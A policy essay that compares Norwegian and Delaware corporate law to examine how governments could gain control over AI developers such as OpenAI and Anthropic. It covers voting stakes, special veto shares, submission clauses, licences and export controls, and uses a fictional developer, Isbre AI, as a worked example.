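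The shares would help start a Public Wealth Fund, an idea that OpenAI has also promoted in a policy paper. Companies would donate the shares, so taxpayers would not have to buy them. The fund would share returns from AI with citizens. To do this, it needs dividends or a rising share price. It doesn't need to choose directors, so shares without votes would work just as well.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a public stake of 50%, ten times as large. In an ordinary Norwegian company, a state with that many shares would be one vote short of electing the board by itself. But the size of a stake only determines the public's share of the profit. A government has to negotiate separately for votes and board seats. The United States, for example, took its stake in Intel without a board seat.

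In *Investing in the public benefit* (October 2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new fund for sharing its gains, subject to shareholders' approval. Its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. The fund might give money to charities, or directly to people who lose work because of AI. Anthropic owns the fund outright, so the public would receive some of the money without owning any of the shares, and the government would gain neither a vote nor a say in how the fund spends its money.

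The talks over OpenAI had not produced an agreement when newspapers reported them. A month earlier, the company had confidentially filed papers for a possible stock market listing without deciding when to go ahead (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Companies often rewrite their share classes before listing, so a government that wanted votes would be wise to ask for them before then.

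### What Delaware law lets shareholders do

The Delaware General Corporation Law lets each company set many of its own rules in its certificate of incorporation, usually called the charter, and in its bylaws, which rank below the charter. The law's default rules compare with Norway's as follows.

| Shareholders want to | Norwegian listed company | Delaware corporation |
|---|---|---|
| Order the board to do something | The general meeting can, within limits | Normally only a request |
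| Change the company's constitution | Two-thirds of the votes and capital at the meeting | The board must propose it, then a majority of all voting shares |
| Call a special meeting | Owners of 5% of the capital can demand one | The board, or anyone the charter or bylaws authorise |
| Remove a director | Majority of votes cast | Normally a majority of all shares that can vote on directors |
| See internal records | Questions at the meeting, or a court-ordered investigation | A set list of records, for a proper purpose |

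Under section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, the board manages the company or directs those who do, unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. If shareholders vote for another month of safety tests, the directors may ignore the vote. Shareholders can change the bylaws without the board's approval, but the Delaware Supreme Court held in *CA, Inc. v. AFSCME Employees Pension Plan* (2008) that bylaws may set out how a board makes decisions, but should not dictate what it decides on particular business questions.

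Under Section 242 of Delaware's corporation law, shareholders can vote on a charter amendment only after the directors adopt a resolution declaring it advisable. If the directors refuse, even an owner of 67% of the company has to replace them before it can amend the charter. By contrast, the Norwegian state, with 67% of Equinor, can propose a new article and pass it over the board's objections.

How quickly the state can replace the directors depends on the company's charter and bylaws. Suppose that Isbre AI, the invented developer whose model turned out, ten days before its release, to be able to help make a biological weapon, were a Delaware corporation in which the state held 51% of the votes. Section 211 of the Delaware General Corporation Law lets the board, and anyone else named in the charter or bylaws, call a special meeting. If they name nobody else, the state might have to wait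 for the next annual meeting, which could be most of a year away.

But section 228 also lets shareholders act without a meeting, by signing a written consent, unless the charter forbids it. If Isbre's charter did not forbid this, the state could remove all the directors and fill their seats on day 0. Listed companies often forbid written consent. Some also have directors serve staggered terms of several years, which normally means that shareholders can remove them only for cause, such as misconduct. Depending on the charter, a state with 51% of the votes could therefore replace the board within hours or only after a year or more. In Norway, it could do so on day 21 at any listed company without a corporate assembly.

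### The right to inspect records

Shareholders who cannot give a company orders can still inspect its records under Section 220 of the Delaware law. Some courts had begun ordering inspections almost as broad as the exchange of evidence in a lawsuit, but Delaware narrowed the right on 25 March 2025, according to *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025).

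Shareholders can now normally see only a limited set of materials, including the charter, recent annual accounts, minutes of board meetings and the papers directors received for their decisions. Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2025) notes that the amendment left a way to get more in some circumstances. A shareholder who wants anything further must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the particular records are necessary and essential, according to Wyrick Robbins' *Amendment of Section 220 of the Delaware General Corporate Law*. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance still considers inspection a useful tool after the first court cases under the new rules, but a company that keeps thorough board records can now hope to hand over little else.

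This is awkward for a government that owns part of an AI developer. If executives at Isbre never sent the dangerous test result to the board, it would not be among the board's papers. The government would also have to give a proper purpose for wanting the result, which means one reasonably related to its interest *as a shareholder*, and protecting the public from a biological weapon is part of its role as a government. Its lawyers could probably meet this requirement by saying that the government suspected mismanagement that might ruin the company, but they would need some evidence. The company also has five business days to respond before the shareholder can go to court, so a demand sent on day 0 could go unanswered until about day 7.

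The right to sue directors under Delaware law suits a state shareholder fairly well. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and section 367 requires them to hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. A government with 5% would qualify, but a lawsuit takes time, and judges are usually reluctant to second-guess directors who have weighed these interests honestly.

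### A charity appoints OpenAI's directors

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that runs OpenAI's business, and holds a special class of its stock called Class N. Under a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI before its October 2025 restructuring, the Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors for as long as the Foundation keeps those shares. Only the Foundation can decide to give them up. Delaware News (2025) reported that Delaware's attorney general obtained the same commitment on appointments.

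The Foundation must also give prior written approval for a sale of the company, a change to its mission, or the issue of any new shares that vote on the election of directors, except shares of an existing class called Class B. A government therefore could not get such shares through a deal with OpenAI's chief executive alone. If the deal meant ending the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, the Foundation would first have to give the California Attorney General 21 days' notice.

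This makes the Foundation's board the nearest thing OpenAI has to a Norwegian general meeting. But the Foundation's directors mostly appoint themselves to the company's board. In November 2025 the two boards had the same members with one exception, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The campaign, which had opposed the company's original plan, warned that if the shared directors were loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire them would be "effectively meaningless". The agreement requires at least one more Foundation director to leave the company's board within a year, and directors on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each.

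The OpenAI Foundation has since announced that David Vélez, the founder of the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American financial company BNY, had joined both boards. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board. In 2023 he had been one of the first trustees of the trust that now elects most of Anthropic's directors. A government with 5% of OpenAI would have had no vote on any of these appointments.

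The exception in November 2025 was Zico Kolter, who chaired the Safety and Security Committee. The committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company. It can require safeguards and can stop a release even if the model stays within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors get. If a dangerous test result appeared at OpenAI ten days before a release, a government would want to reach this committee, but its shares would give it no particular right to do so. Not For Private Gain (2026) still expressed doubt about the committee's power in September, writing that it "supposedly" has an effective right of approval.

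The company's directors must also consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". This protects the public from impatient investors. It would also protect the company from a government shareholder that wanted a model released sooner to raise the share price and help its budget.

The State of California has secured regular meetings with OpenAI, similar to Norway's owner dialogue, without buying a share. Senior people at the company must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and more often if necessary. The two sides agree an agenda in advance, and OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations and its progress towards its mission. California got these terms through its power to supervise charities, which applies to OpenAI because it began as one, so the same method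 would not work at most other developers.

### What 5% or 50% of OpenAI would allow

Shareholders other than the OpenAI Foundation cannot appoint OpenAI's directors, but they can remove them. Not For Private Gain reports that this takes a two-thirds vote, and that these shareholders may remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation, which can also remove directors, held 26% of the common equity after the restructuring. Any shares issued since then will have reduced that percentage, but it is close enough for a rough calculation.

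Suppose that the government bought its shares from investors other than the Foundation, that the shares carried ordinary votes, and that everyone voted.

| | With 5% | With 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint a director | No | No |
| Remove a director alone | No | No |
| Support needed from the remaining investors to remove a director if the Foundation objects | 89% of their votes | 69% of their votes |
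| Stop other shareholders from removing a director | No | Yes |
| Stop a merger or a charter amendment that needs a shareholder vote | No | Yes |
| Meet the ownership threshold to sue over the public-benefit duty | Yes | Yes |

A government with 5% of the votes needs another 61.7% to reach two-thirds. If the Foundation is opposed, the remaining investors hold 69%, so the government needs 89% of their votes. In the same situation, a government with half the shares needs another 16.7% from investors who hold 24%.

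The second figure depends on where the government's shares come from. If OpenAI created new shares for the government until it owned half the company, everyone else's percentage would halve. The Foundation would have 13% and the remaining investors 37%, so the government would need support from holders of only 45% of those investors' shares. Receiving new shares for free would give the government more power against the Foundation than buying the same percentage from investors.

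Suppose the company has nine directors and the government gathers enough votes to remove three. The Foundation would then appoint three more. A year later the government could remove another three, and the Foundation would replace those as well. After a few rounds the Foundation might start choosing people the government could tolerate. That would be real influence, but it would be slow and destructive, and useless in the ten days before a dangerous release.

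The 50% holder's strongest power is to block decisions. Delaware requires a majority of all voting shares for most charter amendments, for a merger and for the sale of nearly all a company's assets, and nobody could reach a majority against an owner of exactly half. The government could not pass these measures alone either, and the Norwegian state has the same problem with its half of Nammo. The Foundation has its own veto over a sale, so a sale would need its approval as well as the government's.

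One more share would put the government over 50%, and OpenAI would then meet the OECD's definition of a state-owned enterprise, even though the government could not appoint any directors.

### Three seats out of seven at Anthropic

Anthropic went public in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Anyone, including a government, can now buy its Class A shares. These shares carry a vote, but it has very little effect because of the company's other classes of stock.

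Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes four classes of Anthropic shares. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the single Class F share, which has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything shareholders decide. The Class A shares together have the other 49.9%, however many exist. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the single Class T share, which elects a majority of the board. Class N shares have the same claim on profits as Class A but no vote, except where the law requires one.

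| Seats on Anthropic's board | Who elects them |
|---|---|
| Four | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Three | Shareholders generally, with the founders' share holding 50.1% of the vote |

The voting figures for Anthropic come from *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the company's final prospectus. A government that bought 5% of the Class A shares would have about 2.5% of the general vote, and one that bought half would have 25%. Even if it bought them all, it would have 49.9% and could not elect any of the three directors against the founders' wishes. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic warned investors in its filing that their votes would rarely change a result.

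Buying 5% of the entire company would help slightly more, because much of the stock, Class N, has no general vote. Amazon holds 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, both in Class N, and Anthropic's own public benefit fund holds about another 5%. If those three holdings make up most of Class N, a government with 5% of the company in Class A shares would have roughly 7.5% of that class and a little under 4% of the general vote. A stake that size would be expensive. The fund's block of 846.8 million shares, also about 5% of the company, was worth around $75 billion at the closing price on 20 November.

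Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic and have no vote on its directors. In Norway, the state has negative control over DNB because it owns just over a third of the company. A state that accepted the same class of Anthropic shares as Amazon and Google could own a third of the company without controlling even the choice of auditor.

An owner of more than half the Class A shares could elect three directors in two cases. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use their share, its votes are cast in the same proportions as those of the Class A shares. The founders' share also disappears if the holding company has fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The Trust would still elect the other four directors, and its share has no expiry date.

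Existing trustees, not shareholders, appoint new trustees by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms. Several of them know government well. Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, Richard Fontaine advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs belongs to a group of scientists who advise the government on national security. But they don't answer to the government, and the Trust would have little independence if they did.

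When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it argued in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that ordinary corporate law pushes directors to put shareholders' financial interests first, and that AI could affect many people who own no shares. The trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, were meant to act for those people. When Vas Narasimhan joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trustees now formed a majority.

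A government might reply that acting for people who own no shares is its job, not the trustees', and that voters can dismiss a government, while the five trustees appoint their own successors. This is a fair objection. But the Trust was designed to keep the board from serving whoever owns the most stock, and for that purpose a state shareholder is like any other owner. The 2023 design did allow very large majorities of shareholders to change the Trust without the trustees' consent. If the founders' shares count in such a vote today, no outside shareholder could reach the required majority without the founders.

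### Norway's oil fund votes on AI

The Norwegian state already owns shares in the American AI developers Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon through its oil fund, which is separate from the ministry's direct holdings. Norges Bank Investment Management, a unit of the central bank, runs the fund and votes its shares at the companies' annual meetings. The fund's mandate limits it to 10% of the votes in a listed company, and it usually owns between 1% and 2%. It has no directors on these boards and could not elect one alone.

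In 2023 the fund's managers published their view of how companies should handle AI. They want boards to take responsibility for how a company develops and uses AI, and companies to be open about their systems and manage the risks to people and society. They also support regulation. Their expectations of companies resemble those the Norwegian ministries set as owners, but a fund with 1% of the shares has much less power to enforce them.

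The fund announces how it will vote five days before each meeting, so other investors can see its decisions in time to follow. In February 2024 it supported a proposal at Apple, another of its large holdings, for a report on how the company used AI and on any ethical guidelines it had adopted. Apple's board opposed the proposal. It failed with about 37.5% of the votes, which is still enough support for a board to take seriously.

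The fund took a similar approach at Microsoft in late 2025, announcing that it would support a proposal for a report on the risks of operating in countries with serious human rights problems. It also said it would vote against keeping Satya Nadella, the chief executive, as chair. The proposal failed and Nadella remained chair. However, each share at Microsoft, Apple and Amazon has one vote and no founder has a majority, so investors who want a change can win if they persuade enough other shareholders.

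A state that bought shares in Meta or Alphabet could not outvote the founders. Both companies have a class of shares that carry ten votes each, and the founders hold most of them. Mark Zuckerberg has about three-fifths of the votes at Meta, although he owns around an eighth of the company. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half the votes at Alphabet. Alphabet also has a class of shares with no votes.

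Shareholders at both companies voted in 2024 on proposals for a report on the risk that generative AI would spread false information. The boards opposed the proposals, and both failed. The founders had enough votes to defeat them however everyone else voted, so results at these companies reflect the founders' views more than those of investors as a whole. Measuring other shareholders' support requires excluding the founders' votes.

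Suppose a proposal at Meta won 37.5% of the votes that Zuckerberg did not control, the same level of support as the one at Apple. The published result would be 15%, because those votes are only about 40% of the total. At Alphabet, the result would be about 18%. Even if every other shareholder at Meta supported the proposal, it would get about 40% and lose.

The oil fund's own vote shrinks in the same way. If it had 1.5% of Meta's ordinary voting shares, it would have about 0.6% of the votes. A government with 5% of those shares would have about 2%. Neither could change a result, even by buying more shares, because Zuckerberg already has a majority of the votes. The fund can still talk to the companies and explain its votes, and it may persuade other investors, but to change a result at Meta it would have to persuade Zuckerberg.

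## Which controls can a state recover without a board seat?

A government without a board seat can recover much of the early information, say in decisions and speed that a seat would give it, but only if it writes the necessary rules before it needs them. It can put some of these rules in the company's articles and others in laws and contracts, which work even if it owns no shares. The vote on the chief executive is the hardest power to recover, since none of the examples below includes one.

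This section again uses the example of Isbre AI, the fictional developer that discovers, ten days before releasing a new model, that the model can help a beginner make a biological weapon.

### Limits in the articles

Section 2-2 of the Act, in Euronext's translation, requires the articles of a Norwegian public company to state what business it is in. Knudsen and Fagernæs point out that the general meeting cannot order the board to act outside the stated purpose unless it amends the articles first. A purpose clause therefore restrains both the directors and the majority owner, including a later minister with different plans for the company.

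Owners can put many other controls into the articles. The articles of Statskog, the state forestry enterprise, limit its borrowing and guarantees. According to the Norwegian Government, the state has used the articles of most unlisted companies to require boards to submit their executive pay guidelines to the general meeting.

Isbre's articles might state that the company develops AI for civilian use and does not publish the weights of its most capable models. This would stop the board from giving the weights away or moving into weapons. It would do nothing about the dangerous test result, because selling access to new models is Isbre's purpose. Adding "safe" to the clause would not help much, since the directors would still decide what counts as safe.

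A state with 34% of the votes could block changes to a purpose clause for decades, but it would need other shareholders' votes to add one, so it should ask for the wording it wants before it buys the shares.

### A duty to ask the owner first

Submission clauses go further by making the board consult the owner before it decides. The strongest current example covers state enterprises, companies that only the state can own. There are eight, including Bane NOR and Statnett, which runs the electricity grid. Under section 23 of the State Enterprises Act of 1991, the board must write to the ministry before it decides anything that is likely to matter significantly to the enterprise's purpose or would greatly change the nature of its business.

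In January 2025, the Norwegian government proposed replacing the 1991 Act with *Lov om statsføretak (statsføretakslova)*, which kept this duty. Parliament approved the new text at first reading that March, with the duty now in section 5-11 (Stortinget's *Lovvedtak 40 (2024–2025)* (2025)). The 1991 Act lapses when the new one takes effect.

Petoro, which manages the state's own share of Norway's oil and gas fields, has a similar duty under section 11-7 of the Petroleum Act. Its board must take major matters to the general meeting. At the annual meeting on 23 June 2026, held on Microsoft Teams, one senior adviser from the trade and industry ministry represented every share (Petoro (2026)).

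Some ordinary limited companies have the duty in their articles. In 2017 these included NRK, the airport operator Avinor and the railway company NSB. Norwegian lawyers call such a rule a "section 10 provision" because it is often section 10 of the articles, as it was at Statoil. The same articles require the board to present a plan for the business at intervals, and the government uses these plans when it reports to parliament on the company.

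A ministry that receives a matter can simply note it or examine it on its merits. Knudsen and Fagernæs advise ministries to examine only matters that affect the company's public task or raise questions of principle, and then only if the board's plan conflicts with the state's aims or there is some other political reason to step in. The ministry can still give orders only through a formal meeting, which under the new Act normally requires a week's notice, or less in an emergency.

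Norwegian law also has stricter controls. In the regional health authorities, the owner decides the most important matters itself, and nobody may sell a hospital without parliament's consent. A state enterprise may not enter a partnership with unlimited liability unless the owner has agreed.

Neither the old nor the new State Enterprises Act sets a deadline for the ministry to answer a submission or specifies what happens if it never answers. This may cause little trouble at a forestry company, where a decision can usually wait. But at Isbre, the board would not know on day 9 whether it could release the model the next day.

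A general submission clause might not cover the release of a new model. These duties bind the board, but executives make many of the decisions a government would care about at today's AI developers. A new model also may not "change the nature" of a company that releases new models all the time. A submission clause for an AI developer would therefore have to name the decisions it covers and bind the chief executive as well. The ministry could not rely on board minutes instead, because a state enterprise can wait up to 14 days after the board approves them before sending them.

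Section 20-4(2) of the Limited Liability Companies Act gives the cabinet a further power over limited companies that the state wholly owns. It covers investments that are large for the company, as well as workforce changes like those in the smelter example. Knudsen and Fagernæs describe it as a power to overrule the corporate assembly. It was still unused in 2017, and they add that wholly owned companies usually agree with their employees not to have an assembly, which may be one reason. If the state wholly owned Isbre and the company had an assembly, the cabinet could use this power to stop a huge data centre or training run, but not the release of a model, because a release is neither an investment nor a reorganisation.

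### A share with a veto

In June 2025 the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel for about $14.9 billion. As one condition of approving the deal, the US government received a single special share that carries veto rights but pays no dividend. US Steel needs the consent of President Trump, or of the Treasury and Commerce departments once he leaves office, before it can move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, shift production abroad or cut the investment that Nippon Steel promised. It also needs consent to close plants, with some exceptions and time limits.

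The government can also appoint one independent director, so US Steel is not a pure example of control without a board seat, although the vetoes do not depend on that director.

The government soon used the share. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. It dropped the plan after Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reportedly told the chief executive that the president would use his veto. The US government could intervene this way with one share and no vote on the board, while the Norwegian minister in the smelter example could not lawfully do so with 51% of the votes.

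At an AI developer, a special share could give the state a veto over selling the company, selling the subsidiary that holds its models, transferring the weights abroad or publishing them. Because the company has to ask before it acts, the state also learns of these plans early. A veto is a poor way to make a company do something. For example, the state cannot order another month of safety tests, though it can withhold consent to one of these actions until the tests are done.

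A state should be careful about how many powers it attaches to a special share. A veto over every model release might make the developer state-owned under the OECD's test, and might also be unlawful in Europe. The European Court of Justice has struck down many special shares because they discourage investors from other countries, and the European Economic Area agreement, which binds Norway, has similar rules on the movement of capital.

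### Stopping a company the state does not own

Norway's best-known recent intervention in a company sale involved no state shares. In February 2021 Rolls-Royce announced that it would sell Bergen Engines, a Norwegian ship-engine maker that supplied and serviced engines for the Norwegian navy, to a Russian-controlled company. In late March the government stopped the sale under section 2-5 of the Security Act, which lets the cabinet intervene in an activity, even a lawful one, that poses a more than insignificant risk to national security. Monica Mæland, who as trade and industry minister had clashed with Telenor's chair over VimpelCom, was now minister of justice and announced the decision.

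The Act did not require a buyer of Bergen Engines to notify the authorities, so the government had to use this general power. Doing so took several weeks, which was quick enough because the sale had not closed. Rolls-Royce later sold the business to a British group for considerably less, so a private owner bore the cost of the intervention.

The same power could apply to a foreign takeover of Isbre, a transfer of its weights or, in a serious enough case, the release itself. The cabinet could use it without calling a shareholders' meeting or winning a vote, but it would have to know about the danger, and the section doesn't give the government regular information about a company. The power is also meant for emergencies. If a government used it every time a developer released a model, it would soon be running a licensing system without the usual rules.

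### Licences and contracts

A licence shifts the burden to the company, which may not act until it has permission and must supply the information needed to get it. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Act 29 November 1996 No. 72 relating to petroleum activities* (1996) gives the Norwegian state ownership of the petroleum under the seabed and the exclusive right to manage it. Equinor needs the government's approval to develop a field, as does any private oil company. This probably helps explain why Norway can stay off Equinor's board, since the decisions that matter most to the country go to the government anyway.

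A licence requirement for releasing frontier models would apply directly to Isbre's decision to release a model, and it would bind Isbre's competitors too. The regulator would still have to check what companies told it, which Norway's trade ministry failed to do with Kongsberg's export papers.

The United States used its export rules in this way in June 2026, when the Commerce Department banned foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's models. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, these were the first American export controls on an AI model instead of hardware. Although the ban covered only foreign users, Anthropic disabled both models worldwide for most of the month. A senior official told reporters that the company had not taken seriously enough a request to fix problems (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's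 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Contracts can cover many of the same decisions if the company has a reason to sign. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a US government institute access to major new models before and after their release. The institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could test the models and suggest improvements, but the agreements gave it no right to stop a release. A government that buys AI services or provides land and electricity could ask for more, such as notice of safety incidents within a day.

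A contract can also take power away from the state. CSIS notes that the US government promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so almost any influence it has over the company must come from something other than its votes.

### How Washington delayed GPT-5.6

In the summer of 2026 the US government held back an OpenAI model for about two weeks without owning a share in the company or ordering the delay. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order that told several agencies to set up voluntary testing of new models before release. The agencies had not finished the testing standards when OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6.

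Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had capabilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos. They worried that hackers and hostile states would get such capabilities (Fortune, 2026).

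OpenAI agreed, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. About 20 organisations got access at first, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Altman also spoke with Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He later called the talks a "collaborative back and forth" (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials*, 2026). OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July.

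OpenAI said the episode ended with it receiving a green light. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the June order, which rules out compulsory federal licensing or clearance of new models, and said that any tests and meetings were voluntary.

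The official seems to have been right about the law, since no statute or binding order required OpenAI to wait. But Tom's Hardware noted that Lutnick had reportedly warned Altman against releasing the model without approval, and his department had just forced a competitor's best models off the market. OpenAI had good reason to think it could not safely refuse.

Government testing can evidently happen early enough to affect a release, and it gives officials better information than a director would get from board papers. OpenAI had shown the government what the model could do before the launch, and the testers could try it themselves. But OpenAI had no published standard to meet, no deadline for the government's answer and nobody to appeal to. The government got the delay and then denied having made the decision. If the model had caused a disaster in late July, it would have been hard to establish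 who had judged it safe.

### A submission clause for an AI developer

A submission clause could set out in advance what Washington improvised. This outline would suit a company like Isbre:

| Decision | When the company must tell the state | Time to answer | If the state does not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release a model that crosses a named danger threshold, or use it widely inside the company | Within a day of the test result | 5 days, which the state can extend once to 21 | The company may go ahead |
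| Publish the weights of such a model or send them abroad | Before it makes any commitment | 30 days | The company may not go ahead |
| Weaken a safety threshold | When it has a draft | 14 days | The company may go ahead |
| Sell the company or a subsidiary that holds its models | Before it signs | 30 days | The company may not go ahead |
| Respond to a theft of weights or another serious incident | Within a day of discovery | None, since this is only a report | The company acts at once |

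Whether the state's silence counts as consent should depend on whether anyone can undo the decision. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers or restore an old safety threshold. Silence should count as consent to such decisions, because otherwise an overworked ministry could paralyse the company without anyone choosing to. A company can't take back published weights, so the state should have to approve their publication explicitly, as it must before a state enterprise enters a partnership with unlimited liability.

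In the Isbre case, the test takes place on day 0 and the company reports it on day 1. Government testers examine the model, and by day 6 the ministry must clear the release or extend the delay, giving its reasons in writing. An extension lasts until day 22 at the latest. If the minister demanded a general meeting on day 1, the 21-day notice period would also end on day 22. A state with 51% of the votes could then elect a new board before anyone released the model.

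A reluctant board could still take the full month the law allows for holding the meeting. The clause should therefore keep the release on hold until the meeting, which would give the board a reason to hurry.

The state can therefore delay a release but cannot refuse it. To stop one permanently, it has to win a vote or use a power such as the Security Act, and the clause gives it time to do either. A state with 5% of the shares would probably lose the vote, but it would have had three weeks to test the model and decide whether the case was serious enough to take to the cabinet.

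If the state owned all of Isbre, it would be enough to put the consent clause in the articles. In a listed Norwegian company, shareholders exercise their authority only through the general meeting, so one shareholder's right to give or withhold consent between meetings would have a firmer legal basis in a statute. Delaware law is more flexible, and US Steel's charter contains such a right. A listed company would also need strict rules on who in the government may see a submission, and a ban on trading, because the other shareholders would not have the same information.

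Enforcement is a weakness. Under the new State Enterprises Act, a contract that exceeds the signatory's authority does not bind the enterprise if the other party knew or should have known this and it would be dishonest to enforce it. A similar rule might undo a sale of Isbre's models to a buyer who had read the articles, but it could not recover weights that thousands of people had already downloaded.

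### Would the clause bring politics back?

The clause would make the minister responsible for whatever happened next, which is the obvious objection to it. Knudsen and Fagernæs write that when a ministry decides a matter submitted to it, it takes on responsibility for a decision that otherwise belongs to the board. They also see reasons for a ministry to limit what it learns about a company, because it may be unable to ignore what it knows. If the state cleared Isbre's model on day 6 and a terrorist used it on day 40, the minister could not tell parliament that the release had been a matter for the board.

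But a minister would probably not escape blame by staying out of such a decision. The Norwegian government fell over the Kings Bay mining accident, although its ministers insisted that safety was the job of the board and managers. The GPT-5.6 episode also suggests that governments will intervene in releases that frighten them, with or without a rule. A clause that set a deadline and required written reasons would at least record who made the decision. Some ministers might prefer to intervene by telephone and leave no record.

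The risk of political direction is more serious. A minister who can delay a release for three weeks can use that power to bargain for favours. She might hint that the tests would go faster if the model's answers about the government's record were more favourable, or if the company built its next data centre in a marginal constituency. Granite City is a warning, because the government obtained its share in the name of national security and soon used it to protect jobs at a single plant.

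Several limits would reduce this risk. The clause could allow the state to object only because of a serious danger to life, critical infrastructure or national security, and let the company challenge an objection in court. It could rule out objections based on what the model says about politics, who may use it, prices, jobs or the location of buildings. It could also require the ministry to publish its reasons as soon as this was safe, and no later than a year after objecting. These limits would not prevent officials from dropping hints in private, and a company that expects to submit another model in six months has an incentive to keep the minister happy.

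The objection is strongest against a broad clause like Statoil's, which covered any matter that raised important political questions. Almost everything a large AI developer does would qualify, so the minister would end up running the company. The objection is weaker against a short list of decisions that could do great and partly irreversible harm.

Even a narrow clause binds only the company the state has invested in. If Isbre waited three weeks while a private competitor released an equally dangerous model, the public would be no safer and the state's shares would be worth less. The minister would then have a financial reason to clear Isbre's next model quickly. A law that applied the same triggers and deadlines to every frontier developer would avoid this, and the state would not need to own shares in any of them.
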